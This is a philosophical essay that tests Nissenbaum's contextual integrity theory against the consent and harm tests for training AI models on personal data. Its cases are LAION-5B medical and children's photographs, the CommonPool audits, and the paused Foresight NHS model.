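# Contextual integrity as a test for when training on personal data wrongs someone

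## Three tests for whether using someone's data wrongs them

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum first named in 2004. It holds that privacy is the flow of information in keeping with the legitimate norms of the social context it comes from. A context is a social setting, such as medicine, friendship or schooling, with its own roles, purposes and rules about information. *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) lists applications of the theory to search engines, facial recognition and contact tracing. The theory can also be applied to generative models, which produce new text, images or sound after learning from very large collections of existing material. Much of that material consists of photographs, recordings and writing by or about real people. Developers often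 obtain it lawfully, but they may still wrong those people by using it. Contextual integrity is one test of whether they do. Two older tests are whether the person agreed and whether the person came to harm.

An everyday case shows how the theory works. A doctor diagnoses a patient with epilepsy and writes to the neurologist who will treat her. A clerk at the neurologist's office then sends a copy of the letter to the patient's employer. The employer and the neurologist receive the same sensitive diagnosis, but most people would think only the clerk did something wrong.

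Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any information flow, or passing of information between parties, by five parameters. These are the subject, who is the person the information is about (here the patient), the sender, the recipient, the type of information (here a diagnosis), and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves, such as confidentiality, consent, legal requirement or payment. Between the two letters, the subject and the type stay the same, but the sender changes from a doctor to a clerk, the recipient changes from a specialist to an employer, and the information is no longer passed on in confidence. Nissenbaum wants all five parameters specified because leaving any of them out can hide the change that people object to. She also wants the parties described by their roles, because an employer,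 for example, can dismiss the patient, which another recipient perhaps could not do.

The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) compares it to a sluicegate. Her example of a condition that opens the gate is the waiver a mortgage applicant signs so that a credit bureau will send a report to the bank. Kumar and colleagues found many more conditions in interviews with fitness tracker users by searching the transcripts for remarks of the form "this is fine if" and sorting the conditions that followed. One person would give the data to a doctor who asked for it but objected to the doctor getting it directly from Fitbit. Another was comfortable with a doctor knowing the information but uneasy about it being kept in a file.

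Scholars disagree on how to classify some conditions. Kumar and colleagues count anonymity as a transmission principle, while privaci.info's *CI Washing Bingo*, a guide to common misuses of contextual integrity (CI), treats it as a fact about the information itself, that it carries no identifiers. The disagreement affects how an analyst describes any project in which a developer strips the names from records before using them.

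The word "context" also needs a definition. In 2012 the Obama White House proposed that companies use personal data in ways consistent with the context in which consumers provided it. Firms and trade bodies took "context" to mean a technology platform, an industry or a company's business model. Nissenbaum objects that if it means a business model, a firm sets its own rules, because any use of data the business needs counts as consistent with the context. She takes a context to be a social domain, such as health care or education, defined above all by its purposes. A context is also different from a place, since a teaching hospital, as Kumar and colleagues point out, belongs to both education and medicine.

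### Privacy in public

The theory began as an answer to a puzzle about information that nobody had hidden. Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, observed that shops, government agencies and list brokers were recording people's ordinary public dealings and merging the records, and that the leading philosophical accounts of privacy barely addressed this. One of her examples was Lotus Marketplace: Households, a CD-ROM database about roughly 120 million people in the United States that the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced in April 1990. It would have included names, addresses, ages, marital status, household income and likely purchases, some of this inferred. The companies cancelled it in January 1991 after an estimated 30,000 letters of protest. Executives maintained that the product would not have violated privacy, and it was hard to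 show that they were wrong using the theories then available. The cancellation set no precedent, and by 1998 data gathering had far outgrown the planned database.

Those theories divided the world into private and public parts and protected the private part. Kafura (2009) explains in *Contextual Integrity*, a set of course slides, that public surveillance of this kind poses no privacy problem under the older principles because it involves no government agent pursuing citizens, no sensitive information and no intrusion into a private space.

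Moving the line between private and public information would not have helped, because the objection concerns who passes information to whom, and on what terms. A neighbour knows a family's address and a bank knows its income, and nobody minds. Treating addresses and incomes as private would put the neighbour and the bank under suspicion, while treating them as public would allow the database. Nissenbaum illustrated the point in 2019 with a shopping cart. For privacy, ten people seeing its contents on ten occasions is different from one party recording them all.

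Nissenbaum's essay *Privacy in Context* (2007) discusses a similar case involving road tolls. Drivers who pay cash at a toll plaza are in plain view, but the toll collector does not know who they are and will soon forget them. An electronic tag sends the vehicle's identity number to a central database, which links it to past trips and credit card details, stores it permanently and makes it available to many other people. The drivers are in public either way, but the tag changes the type of information, who receives it and on what terms. Nissenbaum concludes in her 2010 book of the same title that the distinction between public and private obscures more than it clarifies.

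Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, had already replaced the single dividing line with the norms of many separate settings. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, recounts that she started from the idea that every area of life has norms of information flow, including streets and shops. At that stage she used two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness covered what people may reveal in a setting. For example, a patient tells a doctor about her body but has no reason to mention her salary. Norms of distribution covered where the information may go afterwards. When she and others tried to formalise the theory, they found that both kinds worked in the same way and folded them into the list of parameters.

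The picture of separate settings draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice". Walzer held that different social goods, such as medical care, political office and money, should each be distributed on their own grounds. Injustice arises when people who are ahead in one sphere use their position to take goods that belong to another, as when someone uses money to buy office. Nissenbaum applied this idea to information. An employer who obtains a diagnosis uses power in the labour market to get something that medicine distributes on medical grounds. This is why the 2004 article calls public surveillance an injustice and even a tyranny, which is Walzer's term for this kind of injustice between spheres.

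### How the procedure runs

Nissenbaum's 2010 book turns the theory into a nine-step procedure, which Internet2, a networking consortium of American universities, reproduces among its extracts from the book. In the early steps, an analyst describes the new practice as a set of information flows, names the context, and fills in the five parameters for the flow before and after the change. The analyst then looks for entrenched norms, the written or unwritten rules about information that people in the context already follow and expect. These norms are distinct from both the law and individual preferences, and privaci.info lists confusing them with either one among the common misuses of the theory.

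If the new flow departs from an entrenched norm, the analyst flags a prima facie violation, which is a presumption against the practice that further argument may defeat. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* allows for two other results. If the flow fits the norms, it passes and the analysis stops. If no norm covers the flow, the analyst goes straight to evaluation.

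Some evidence about norms comes from surveys in which Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin, a scholar of technology ethics, varied the parameters in short descriptions of data practices and asked people how acceptable each practice was. In the lecture *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2025) reports that respondents cared about the source of information even when it was already in a public record. This is good evidence that people don't simply sort information into public and private. But the surveys measure expectations, which may be unreasonable or unjust.

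The evaluation has three layers. First, the analyst asks how the old and new flows affect the interests of everyone involved, including shifts of power between them. Second, the analyst considers how the flows affect general moral and political values, such as fairness, autonomy and democracy. Third, the analyst asks which flow better serves the purposes of the context itself. Nissenbaum regards this last layer as what separates her theory from many others.

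The three tests uphold the presumption against the clerk's copy of the letter. The employer may gain from it, if only by avoiding some cost or inconvenience, but the patient could lose her job. Fairness also counts against the copy, assuming her condition does not affect her work. So do the purposes of medicine, because if people expect their diagnoses to reach their employers, some will lie to their doctors and others will stay away. Medicine then becomes less effective, and if a disease is contagious, other people are harmed too.

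A practice that breaks an entrenched norm can still be justified. In many places, doctors must report certain infectious diseases to public health officials, whether or not the patient agrees. This departs from strict confidentiality, but Nissenbaum accepts it in her book because such reports help stop disease from spreading, which is part of the purpose of health care. New technology can also create information flows that are better than the old ones, and she counts cheap new forms of communication among them. In 2007 Nissenbaum described a violation of contextual integrity as a "warning signal". Showing that a practice breaks an entrenched norm therefore gives a reason for suspicion but doesn't settle whether the practice is wrong.

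Nissenbaum favors the old norm by default because an entrenched norm usually reflects a settlement that people with many different interests have reached over time and should not discard lightly. She concedes that some norms are entrenched because they suit the powerful, and hopes that the evaluation will expose them. Critics doubt that the evaluation can settle much, and *Trojan Horse*, an article on how judges might apply the theory, reports one complaint that the theory yields no determinate results.

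A use of data violates contextual integrity if it produces a flow of information that departs from an entrenched norm of the context and does not serve the affected interests, general moral values and the purposes of the context better than the flow it replaces. Where no norm exists, the test depends only on how well the new flow serves those interests, values and purposes.

### Consent, harm and wrong

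According to the consent test, using someone's data wrongs them when they have not validly agreed to that use. Agreement is valid only if the person is capable of deciding, knows in substance what the use will be, and can refuse without unreasonable hardship. It must also cover this use and not only some earlier one. For example, a patient who agrees to a referral has agreed to the letter to the neurologist, but not to a copy of it being used for training.

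The test is attractive because it leaves the decision with the person concerned. But people rightly pass on information about one another all the time without asking. Witnesses testify, friends describe dinner parties, and doctors report cases of tuberculosis. A defender of the test can reply that consent matters only where the person had a claim to decide. That seems right, but the defender then needs another theory to determine when people have such a claim.

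Another objection concerns how companies collect consent. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argued that clearer privacy policies cannot fix notice and consent, because the practice assumes that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. This is an objection to the practice more than to the consent test, since a strict believer in consent can accept the argument and conclude that most online agreements are invalid. Under contextual integrity, consent is only one of many transmission principles, and some norms require it while others do not. In her 2025 lecture, Nissenbaum said that consent "may be neither necessary nor sufficient".

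According to the harm test, using someone's data wrongs them when it sets back their interests, such as their health, income, safety, reputation or peace of mind. The usual way to identify a setback is to compare how the person fares given the use with how she would have fared without it. If she is worse off, the difference is the harm. By this measure, the patient who loses her job over the copied letter has been harmed. If the employer throws the letter away unread, she has been put at risk but not harmed, though people who favour the harm test disagree about whether being put at risk is itself a setback.

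Harming someone is different from wronging them, so the harm test has to explain how the two are connected. To wrong someone is to breach a duty owed to them, which gives that person in particular a complaint. A baker who opens a better shop across the street may ruin the old baker, but breaches no duty to him. A stranger commits a harmless wrong if he lets himself into a house, sits in the kitchen for an hour and leaves everything as he found it. He breaches a duty to the owner, even though the owner is no worse off and may never find out.

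Taken literally, the harm test gets both cases wrong, because it finds a wrong in the bakery case but not in the kitchen case. The bakery case is fairly easy to fix by counting only setbacks that the person has a claim against others not to suffer. The kitchen case is harder. One could say that the owner has an interest in controlling who enters the house, so the intruder did set back an interest. But if every breach of a claim counts as a setback, no wrong is harmless, and the harm test becomes the same as the view it was meant to compete with. The same problem arises with images that only their maker ever sees.

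Small changes to the medical example are enough to pull the three tests apart.

| What happens to the diagnosis | Contextual integrity | Consent test | Harm test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor sends it to a neurologist and the patient agrees | Fits the norm | No wrong | No wrong |
| The clerk copies it to the employer, who dismisses her | Violation | Wrong | Wrong |
| The clerk copies it to the employer, who never reads it | Violation | Wrong | No wrong, unless risk counts |
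| A doctor reports another patient's infection to health officials against his wishes, and he loses a week's pay | Departure that the evaluation accepts | Wrong | Wrong, unless the test exempts justified setbacks |

### From a bad practice to a wronged person

A violation of contextual integrity is not by itself a wrong to anyone in particular. The consent and harm tests start from a person who did not agree or who is worse off, whereas contextual integrity starts from a practice. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, notes that Nissenbaum examines the normative standards that guide the flow of information rather than focusing on the interests and rights of individuals. Even the right that Nissenbaum defends in her 2010 book is general. In the extracts at Internet2, it is a right to live in a world where people's expectations about personal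 information "are, for the most part, met". That can be true even if one clerk copies one letter, so the patient's complaint about her own letter needs further support.

There are also breaches that do not wrong the subject. Ballot secrecy protects voters from intimidation and elections from vote buying. Suppose a voter shows her marked ballot to a party agent to prove how she voted. She has broken the norm, but since she is both the sender and the subject of the information, it would be odd to say that she has wronged herself. If anyone has a complaint, it is her fellow citizens, because their election has become easier to buy. Or suppose a hospital requires doctors to send every referral on a standard form, and a doctor telephones instead. The doctor has broken a norm about how medical information is sent, but has not deprived the patient of anything she was owed.

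Large scandals can involve both kinds of complaint. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used Facebook data to try to influence voters. Nissenbaum treats the affair as damaging both democratic government and the users whose data was used. The damage to democratic government affects everyone, including people who never had a Facebook account.

To get from contextual integrity to a wrong, then, the argument needs a premise of its own, which is the third line here:

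1. The practice produces a flow that departs from an entrenched norm.
2. The evaluation does not justify the departure.
3. The breached norm protects a claim of the subject. Other people owe it to her to follow the norm.
4. So the practice wrongs her.

In 2004 Nissenbaum inferred a violation of a right to privacy directly from a violation of contextual integrity, which seems to assume something like the third line. That assumption is harmless in medicine, because few people doubt that a doctor owes confidentiality to the patient, but in other settings it needs an argument.

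One sign that a norm protects the subject's claim is that she can waive it. A patient can release her doctor from confidentiality by signing a form, which suggests that the doctor owed the duty to her, whereas a voter cannot release herself from the rules of the polling station. The sign is fallible, since some duties to a person remain even after she gives permission. Using it also makes the test depend on consent again. Asking what the claim is for instead usually leads to some interest of the subject, which is where the harm test begins. Contextual integrity may therefore be less independent of the consent and harm tests in deciding who is wronged than in deciding which practices are bad.

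The premise faces two further doubts. First, *Do patients and research subjects have a right to receive their genomic raw data?*, an ethical and legal analysis, is sceptical that existing information norms carry much moral force of their own. Nissenbaum can answer that only legitimate norms count and that the evaluation checks for legitimacy. But a norm can be legitimate for reasons that have little to do with the subject, as the ballot shows. Second, some practices are so new that no norm covers them. The evaluation may still condemn such a practice, but the premise doesn't apply because no norm has been breached. Anyone who argues that the practice wrongs a particular person must ground that person's claim in something else. Eight cases, from scraped photographs to deepfakes nobody else sees, will test whether the premise holds and how often it applies.

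### What training does to data

A generative model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and the arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. To train a text model, developers split documents into words and parts of words. The model takes a sequence of these pieces and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A program then compares these probabilities with the piece that came next in the document and adjusts the weights slightly to make that piece more likely.

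The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right piece. If that probability was 0.02, the error is about 3.9. If an adjustment raises it to 0.03, the error falls to about 3.5. Training consists of a huge number of these small adjustments. Many image models learn in a related way. Developers add random noise to a captioned picture, and the model learns to predict the noise so that it can remove it. Speech models learn from recordings in broadly similar ways.

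A trained model can run without its training documents, and it doesn't look up a stored post to answer a question unless someone has connected it to a search tool. Its weights mostly hold what many examples had in common, such as grammar, the usual shape of a face, and the sort of thing people write on medical forums. But its output can still concern a particular person, through either memorization or recombination. Memorization is the storing of training data closely enough to reproduce it, which is more likely when the same text or picture appears many times. In recombination, the model uses separate pieces of data to produce something new about a person or resembling them. It might link a real name to an illness, or show a real person's face in a place they have never been.

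Something might go wrong for the person whose data is used at four stages: data collection, training, the model's output, and the circulation of that output. Suppose the patient with epilepsy once described her seizures, under her own name, on an open forum for patients.

At collection, a company copies the forum, and the five parameters describe this easily. The information is a patient's account of an illness. The patient wrote it for fellow sufferers, but the recipient is now a technology company. The terms of sharing have changed from conversation among patients to bulk copying by anyone able to do it.

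Training is a harder case because the company already holds the post. No one new has to receive it, so a description in terms of sender and recipient may show no change. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta had urged her to add a parameter for use. In 2019 she wrote that she was increasingly persuaded, because companies could get data by buying one another even where rules restricted the flow between them. Training on data a company already holds raises the same difficulty more clearly, since only the use has changed.

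Another problem is that norms attach to information people understand, such as a diagnosis or a vote, and not to what Nissenbaum calls data primitives. The electrical pulse of a mouse click or a bare set of coordinates means nothing until someone interprets it. She had sensors and clicks in mind, but a model's weights seem to pose a similar problem. An ordinary reader could not find the patient's seizures in them, and people have no settled expectations about where such numbers may go.

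The consent test is easy to apply at this stage, since one can ask whether the patient agreed to training. The harm test works poorly here, because removing her single post from the collection would leave the model almost exactly the same. The comparison therefore shows almost no setback from training itself.

When a chatbot outputs personal information, there is again a recognisable flow. Suppose a stranger types the patient's name and the chatbot replies that she has epilepsy. The sender is now the company that runs the chatbot, and the recipient is whoever asked. The reply may repeat her post, or it may be a possibly wrong inference from several pieces of data. If the stranger forwards it to her employer, that is circulation, which has a new sender and a new recipient, and she may well lose her job.

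The status of the original post does not settle what may be done with data derived from it. Nissenbaum describes a "data food chain" in which higher-order data derives from lower-order data, as larger animals live off smaller ones. The American retailer Target, for example, worked out from shopping records which of its customers were pregnant. Nissenbaum denies that a company entitled to such records is therefore entitled to whatever it can infer from them, though companies tend to reason this way. Suppose a health insurer buys a fitness-tracking company and predicts heart disease from weight, diet and step counts. People expect information about heart disease to be shared under the rules of medical confidentiality, and being able to derive it from step counts does not relax those rules.

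A restriction on a product does not automatically apply to its ingredients either, though sometimes it should. Ammonium nitrate is harmless as a fertiliser on a field, but the United States government proposed a register of people who buy large amounts of it, because bombers use it. Americans also came to accept tighter limits on social security numbers once it was clear how much fraud those numbers made possible. In each case, the judgement about the product was a reason to reconsider the ingredient, but someone still had to weigh that reason against the ingredient's ordinary uses.

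Nissenbaum concludes that whether a flow of information is morally acceptable does not depend on the inference that made it possible. For a generative model, this means that the patient's decision to post on an open forum does not make it acceptable for a chatbot to reveal her diagnosis to her employer, because that flow carries the diagnosis from a technology company to someone with power over her livelihood. It also means that the chatbot's answer does not prove that copying the forum was wrong from the start, since the company could have kept the post and prevented the answer.

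## Photographs scraped from the web into image training sets

In September 2022 a Californian artist who goes by Lapine uploaded a recent photograph of herself to Have I Been Trained, a website that searches image training sets for matching pictures. It returned two photographs of her face that her surgeon had taken in 2013, before and after surgery. The site found them through LAION-5B, a list of links to 5.85 billion captioned pictures on the web. LAION, a German nonprofit, compiled the list for research, and companies used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney.

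The fullest account is Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022). Ars Technica checked records and photographs that Lapine supplied, confirmed that LAION-5B linked to medical images of her, and found thousands of similar pictures of other patients. According to Ars Technica, Lapine had signed a form that authorised only her doctor's private use of the photographs. The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* describes the form as permission for her personal records only. Neither version allows publication. The surgeon died in 2018, and Lapine suspects that someone took the pictures from his files afterwards, but nobody has shown how they reached the web. A Scientific American reporter later said that the picture was linked to Lapine's name, but Ars Technica reported that it was not. This discrepancy matters for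 whether she was harmed.

| | Clinic to file | File to web | Web to training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Lapine, as a patient | Lapine | Lapine, without her name |
| Sender | Her surgeon | Unknown | The website hosting the pictures |
| Recipient | The surgeon's practice | Anyone online | LAION, then developers |
| Type of information | Clinical photographs of her face | The same | The same, with a caption |
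| Transmission principle | In confidence, for the doctor's use | None that she accepted | Automatic bulk collection of whatever is reachable |

The clearest breach was moving the photographs from Lapine's medical file to the web. Medical confidentiality forbids this, and because doctors owe it to the patient, whoever released the photographs wronged Lapine in particular. LAION did not release them, and its software could not determine where they came from. Lapine's comparison to receiving stolen property is a good one, because someone who buys a stolen bicycle in good faith may be blameless, but the owner can still ask for it back.

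When a friend of Lapine's asked for the pictures to be removed, an engineer replied on LAION's chat server that the best course was to ask the hosting website to take them down, since LAION hosted none of them. LAION's removal form for Europeans covered only pictures that came with a name. Ignorance excused LAION until the request, but after that it knew its list linked to a patient's confidential photographs, and leaving the links in place extended the original breach.

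### Photographs that families posted

Most pictures of people in these sets were posted online rather than leaked from a file. Human Rights Watch (2024) found 170 photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B. One shows a two-year-old touching her newborn sister's fingers, and its caption and embedded data give both girls' names and the exact location of the hospital. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) described 190 photographs of Australian children, including one of two small boys with paintbrushes whose caption gives their full names, their ages and their preschool in Perth. Children and relatives had posted some of these pictures on blogs and sharing sites, while schools and hired photographers had uploaded others.

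Suppose a parent posts such a picture on a family blog that anyone can open. The subject is the child, the sender is the parent and the type of information is a family photograph. The transmission principle is much harder to state. LAION breaks it if the picture is meant only for family and friends, but not if anyone who finds the picture may look. Human Rights Watch notes that few people originally saw many of the pictures and that they did not seem possible to find through an online search. Legal scholars call this practical obscurity. It shows that parents relied on the pictures being hard to find, but relying on something does not make it a norm. Two people talking on an empty beach rely on nobody being near, but a passing walker who overhears them does nothing wrong.

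One of the Australian pictures is easier to judge. It came from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams. The video's maker had set it to "unlisted" to keep it out of the site's search results, and YouTube's terms forbid harvesting faces in most circumstances. Scraping the video broke a norm because the sender had limited the audience and a written rule supported that limit.

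Some norms also change over a picture's lifetime. Human Rights Watch notes that during periods of mourning, many First Nations peoples in Australia restrict the reproduction of photographs of people who have died. A family that takes a picture off its own page during mourning still cannot recall the copies developers have downloaded.

LAION confirmed that the photographs were in LAION-5B and promised to remove them. It also said that children and their guardians were responsible for taking personal photographs off the internet. It had already withdrawn the dataset in December 2023, after researchers at Stanford found links to child abuse imagery, and it released a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion links in August 2024. LAION (2024) logged 399 links from Human Rights Watch and judged that only some led to private information, but removed every match. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian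 and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirmed the removal and counted 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the pictures it had found.

Deleting a link to a picture does not change a model already trained on that picture. Emad Mostaque, then head of the company behind Stable Diffusion, told Ars Technica that further training could reduce a picture's influence on the model, but he offered no plan for people who asked for this.

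### How many people, and how many refusals

The Human Rights Watch reports are not based on a random sample, so they do not show how common such pictures are. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing this by auditing DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion links and captions that researchers released in 2023. CommonPool draws on the same web archive as LAION-5B, Common Crawl, and the two sets overlap substantially. People have downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions more than two million times, but companies rarely disclose their training data, so it is unclear which commercial models have used it.

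In April 2025, the team downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1% of the dataset. Software flagged possible personal information, and the researchers checked the flagged items by eye. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates. To count résumés, they searched for telltale words, which returned 3,634 pictures, and discarded all but 805 as illegible, obviously fake or not résumés. They then kept only the 168 that matched a real person's online profile or news coverage on at least three details, such as employer and graduation year. Multiplying by a thousand gives an estimate of 168,000 in the full set, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 136,000 to 200,000.

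To count faces, the auditors used a smaller random sample of 100,000 pictures. CommonPool's creators had run a face detector over the set so that the standard download would blur every face it found. The auditors ran a second detector on the sample and looked at 1,445 pictures in which it found a face and the first had found none. Of these, 854 showed real people. Scaling from the sample to the full set gives an estimate of about 109 million pictures with human faces that the first detector missed, with an interval of 100 to 119 million.

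Both figures are probably too low, because the searches missed things. But most of the unblurred faces covered less than 400 square pixels, and many would be hard to recognise. The estimates also describe the set as its creators released it. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the sample no longer worked.

The résumés are a better test case for contextual integrity than the faces, because the terms on which they were shared are easy to state. A job seeker posts a résumé for employers to read. Some résumés in the sample disclosed a disability, the birth dates of the applicant's children, or the phone number of a referee, who had agreed, at most, to a call from an employer.

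Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, searched the same set for signs that owners objected to such use. Among 47.7 million pictures with English captions, 1.22 million had a copyright notice in the caption, the picture or its embedded data, which suggests about 122 million in the full set. The team also labelled 955 random pictures by hand and found watermarks on 106, so the true share with watermarks is probably between 9% and 13%. Of the pictures from the 50 largest web domains, 60% came from sites whose terms forbid scraping.

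Developers could screen out some of these pictures, but the tools are poor. LAION published a watermark score for each picture. In a test at the standard threshold, the score caught only about half of the watermarked pictures, and two thirds of the pictures it flagged had no watermark.

Websites can also refuse scraping through robots.txt, a file listing which pages crawlers may fetch. Common Crawl obeys these files, yet many sites in CommonPool now ban its crawler. Lee and colleagues suspect that the sites added the ban after Common Crawl had archived their pages. The bans do not stop people who download CommonPool now, because their software does not identify itself as one of the banned crawlers.

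Most of these refusals come from photographers and website operators. A watermark on a wedding picture protects the photographer's business but doesn't indicate what the bride wants. So the study shows that developers ignore many refusals, but it cannot show how many people in the pictures object.

### Which practice to compare scraping with

An analyst has to compare scraping with some established practice to tell whether it departs from a norm. At least four practices could be used for the comparison, and they give different results.

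Scraping departs from the norm when compared with viewing. Visitors to an open page may look at a picture and remember it, but they do not collect billions of others at the same time. Nissenbaum illustrated this difference with the shopping cart. Some website operators make the same distinction. Hong and colleagues found servers that blocked the download script but still showed the pictures to people using a browser.

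Web archives copy pages in bulk without asking, and *The Great Scrape* (Solove and Hartzog, 2024) acknowledges that this kind of scraping also makes search engines and scientific research possible. If archiving a family blog is acceptable, it is hard to see why collecting its pictures breaks a rule. But tolerance for archiving may be shrinking. Among pictures from sites whose robots.txt files mention Common Crawl's crawler, 89% came from sites that ban it entirely.

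LAION prefers to compare its datasets to search engines, and its *Questions, answered* calls them "simply indexes to the internet". When the photographer Robert Kneschke asked LAION to remove his work, its lawyers replied that it kept only links and so had no pictures to delete, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Dataset Demands Money from Photographer* (2023). On this comparison, the list itself passes the test, since search engines also store addresses and descriptions. But LAION had downloaded the pictures to score how well they matched their captions before discarding them, and anyone who trains a model on the list has to download them again. A search engine also sends people to the page where a picture appears, whereas these lists leave that page out. Website operators seem to see a difference too. Among pictures from sites whose robots.txt files named OpenAI's crawler, 93% came from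 sites that banned it completely, but no site that named Google's image crawler banned that crawler completely.

The last candidate is the norm of asking permission before copying. A publisher who wants a stranger's family photograph for a textbook would normally ask, so a developer departs from the norm as soon as they download the photograph without asking. Even this norm has exceptions. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* gives the example of a political meme, whose maker may not need permission under American copyright law.

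So scraping a single family photograph passes the test if it is treated as archiving or indexing and fails if it is treated as viewing or copying. Prégent argues that this kind of result exposes a flaw in the theory, which she calls the problem of invalid comparison. Her example comes from Nissenbaum's 2010 book, where Nissenbaum compared web search with using a library to decide whether search companies may log what people look up. Librarians keep borrowing records strictly confidential, so Nissenbaum concluded that search records deserve similar protection. Prégent objects that an information norm gets its authority from the context that shaped it. Librarians' confidentiality grew out of the purposes and history of libraries, so in her view it has no authority over search engines.

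The choice of comparison is also open to abuse. Nissenbaum compared the web to a library because both are public stores of knowledge, but so are newspapers, magazines and the Yellow Pages, where the norm is open access. An analyst who started from those would find nothing wrong with the logging. Prégent would therefore allow comparisons only within one context, as when a library moves its paper records to a computer.

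The best reply is that the comparison only raises a suspicion. The evaluation then judges the new practice on its own merits, so a badly chosen comparison need not make the final verdict wrong. Prégent answers that a practice is evaluated only if the comparison flags it. If an analyst compares scraping with archiving, scraping passes and is never evaluated. She adds that people disagree about the purposes of a context as much as about its norms.

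Her answer works against the procedure as Nissenbaum wrote it, but a small change would fix the procedure: an analyst can apply the reason for a norm instead of the norm itself. Librarians keep records confidential because people read less freely when someone is watching, and that is also true of web searches. People accept archives because they preserve a public record, and search engines because they help readers find a page. Neither reason applies to training a commercial image generator on photographs of a toddler's birthday party. People's acceptance of archives and search engines therefore doesn't extend to training, and the analyst should go straight to the evaluation, as the theory already allows where no norm exists.

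For children's photographs, the evaluation goes against scraping. Families share pictures to stay close, and some will stop if they expect strangers to collect them. Each picture helps the developer a little, but the family permanently loses control of it and gets no benefit it chose. It is also unclear whether training needs the faces. Hong and colleagues report that when CommonPool's creators trained models to match pictures with text, the models did about equally well whether or not the faces were blurred. An image generator might need faces more, but hardly those of named children. The case against scraping is weaker for an adult in the background of a street scene, who loses very little.

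Even with this repair, if no norm covered the scraping of an open family blog, the premise that links a violation to a wronged person does not apply. An evaluator can then condemn the practice without showing that it wronged this child. Nissenbaum has conceded that analysts sometimes cannot find a relevant norm, but argues that rival theories of privacy do no better in those cases. That may be true of the theories she had in mind, but the consent test does not require an established norm.

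### Consent and harm

Using Lapine's photographs clearly fails that test, since she limited them to her doctor's use and nobody asked her about anything else. Using most family pictures fails it too. Parents who posted a picture in 2012 agreed to let visitors see it, but they could not have agreed to its use in training a kind of product they had never heard of, and a baby could not agree to anything. CommonPool's distributor offers a tool people can use to remove their own data, but it helps only those who already know they are in the set.

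A test based on consent would also condemn search engines, archives and most of the newspapers whose crowd scenes ended up in the sets, because they did not ask the people pictured either. A defender of the test can say that a named child has a stronger claim to decide than a face in a crowd. But consent alone does not explain why, and the explanation probably involves the audience the picture was meant for, which is what contextual integrity is about.

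The harm test gives different results for collecting photographs and for training on them. A public list that ties a child's face to a name and a preschool puts that child at risk, even if no one trains a model on it. Information about the two boys in Perth did not seem to exist anywhere else online. Training on their picture, like training on the patient's forum post, hardly changes the model. Human Rights Watch argues that such pictures together help models produce convincing fakes of any child, and it reports that at least 85 girls in Brazil had faced harassment from classmates who made sexual deepfakes of them. The classmates used photographs from the girls' own social media profiles. If the training pictures contributed to that harm, it fell on the girls in the deepfakes, who need not have been in the training set. The harm test can therefore count against training on such pictures without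 showing that it wrongs the children in them.

Lapine's distress is a setback, and she stopped making AI art, but she was upset because she found out. If she had never searched, only risk would have counted under the harm test. By Ars Technica's account, that risk was modest because her name was not attached and nobody could simply generate her face.

Models sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly, but many pictures never visibly affect any output. Training on those pictures wrongs no one under the harm test, but under the consent test it wrongs anyone who had a claim to be asked. Under contextual integrity, the answer depends on how the developer got the picture. If it came from a patient's file or an unlisted video, using it is like a stranger spending an hour in someone else's kitchen, which is wrong even if it leaves no trace. If a parent put it on an open page, the developer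 is more like someone who photographs the house from the street, and anyone who calls that a wrong to the child must first show that the child had a claim against the picture being collected.

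## Patient records reused to train a medical model in England

Foresight is a generative model that predicts a patient's next medical events. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people, roughly the whole population of England, inside a secure computing environment belonging to NHS England, which runs the country's public health service. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training data contained over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types, such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions, from November 2018 to December 2023. Unlike Lapine's clinical photographs, which ended up on the open web, these records never left the health service, and only medical researchers worked with them. Family doctors still objected strongly enough to stop the project.

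Some of this data came from general practitioners (GPs). NHS England began collecting coded GP records across the country in 2020. A joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), their professional body, backed the plan that April as a "tactical solution" for the emergency. NHS England (2026) still tells patients that it uses this collection for Covid-19 purposes, apart from a recent exception for people who agree to join particular studies. Those purposes include research on the disease and on the recovery of health services. NHS England also promised to consult the BMA and the RCGP on every request for the data, and to send requests for individual patients' records to two advisory groups.

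The researchers announced Foresight in May 2025. The joint committee wrote to NHS England that it was "very surprised and extremely concerned", according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. RCGP (2025) wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". The committee asked NHS England to stop the processing and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review, as reported in Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

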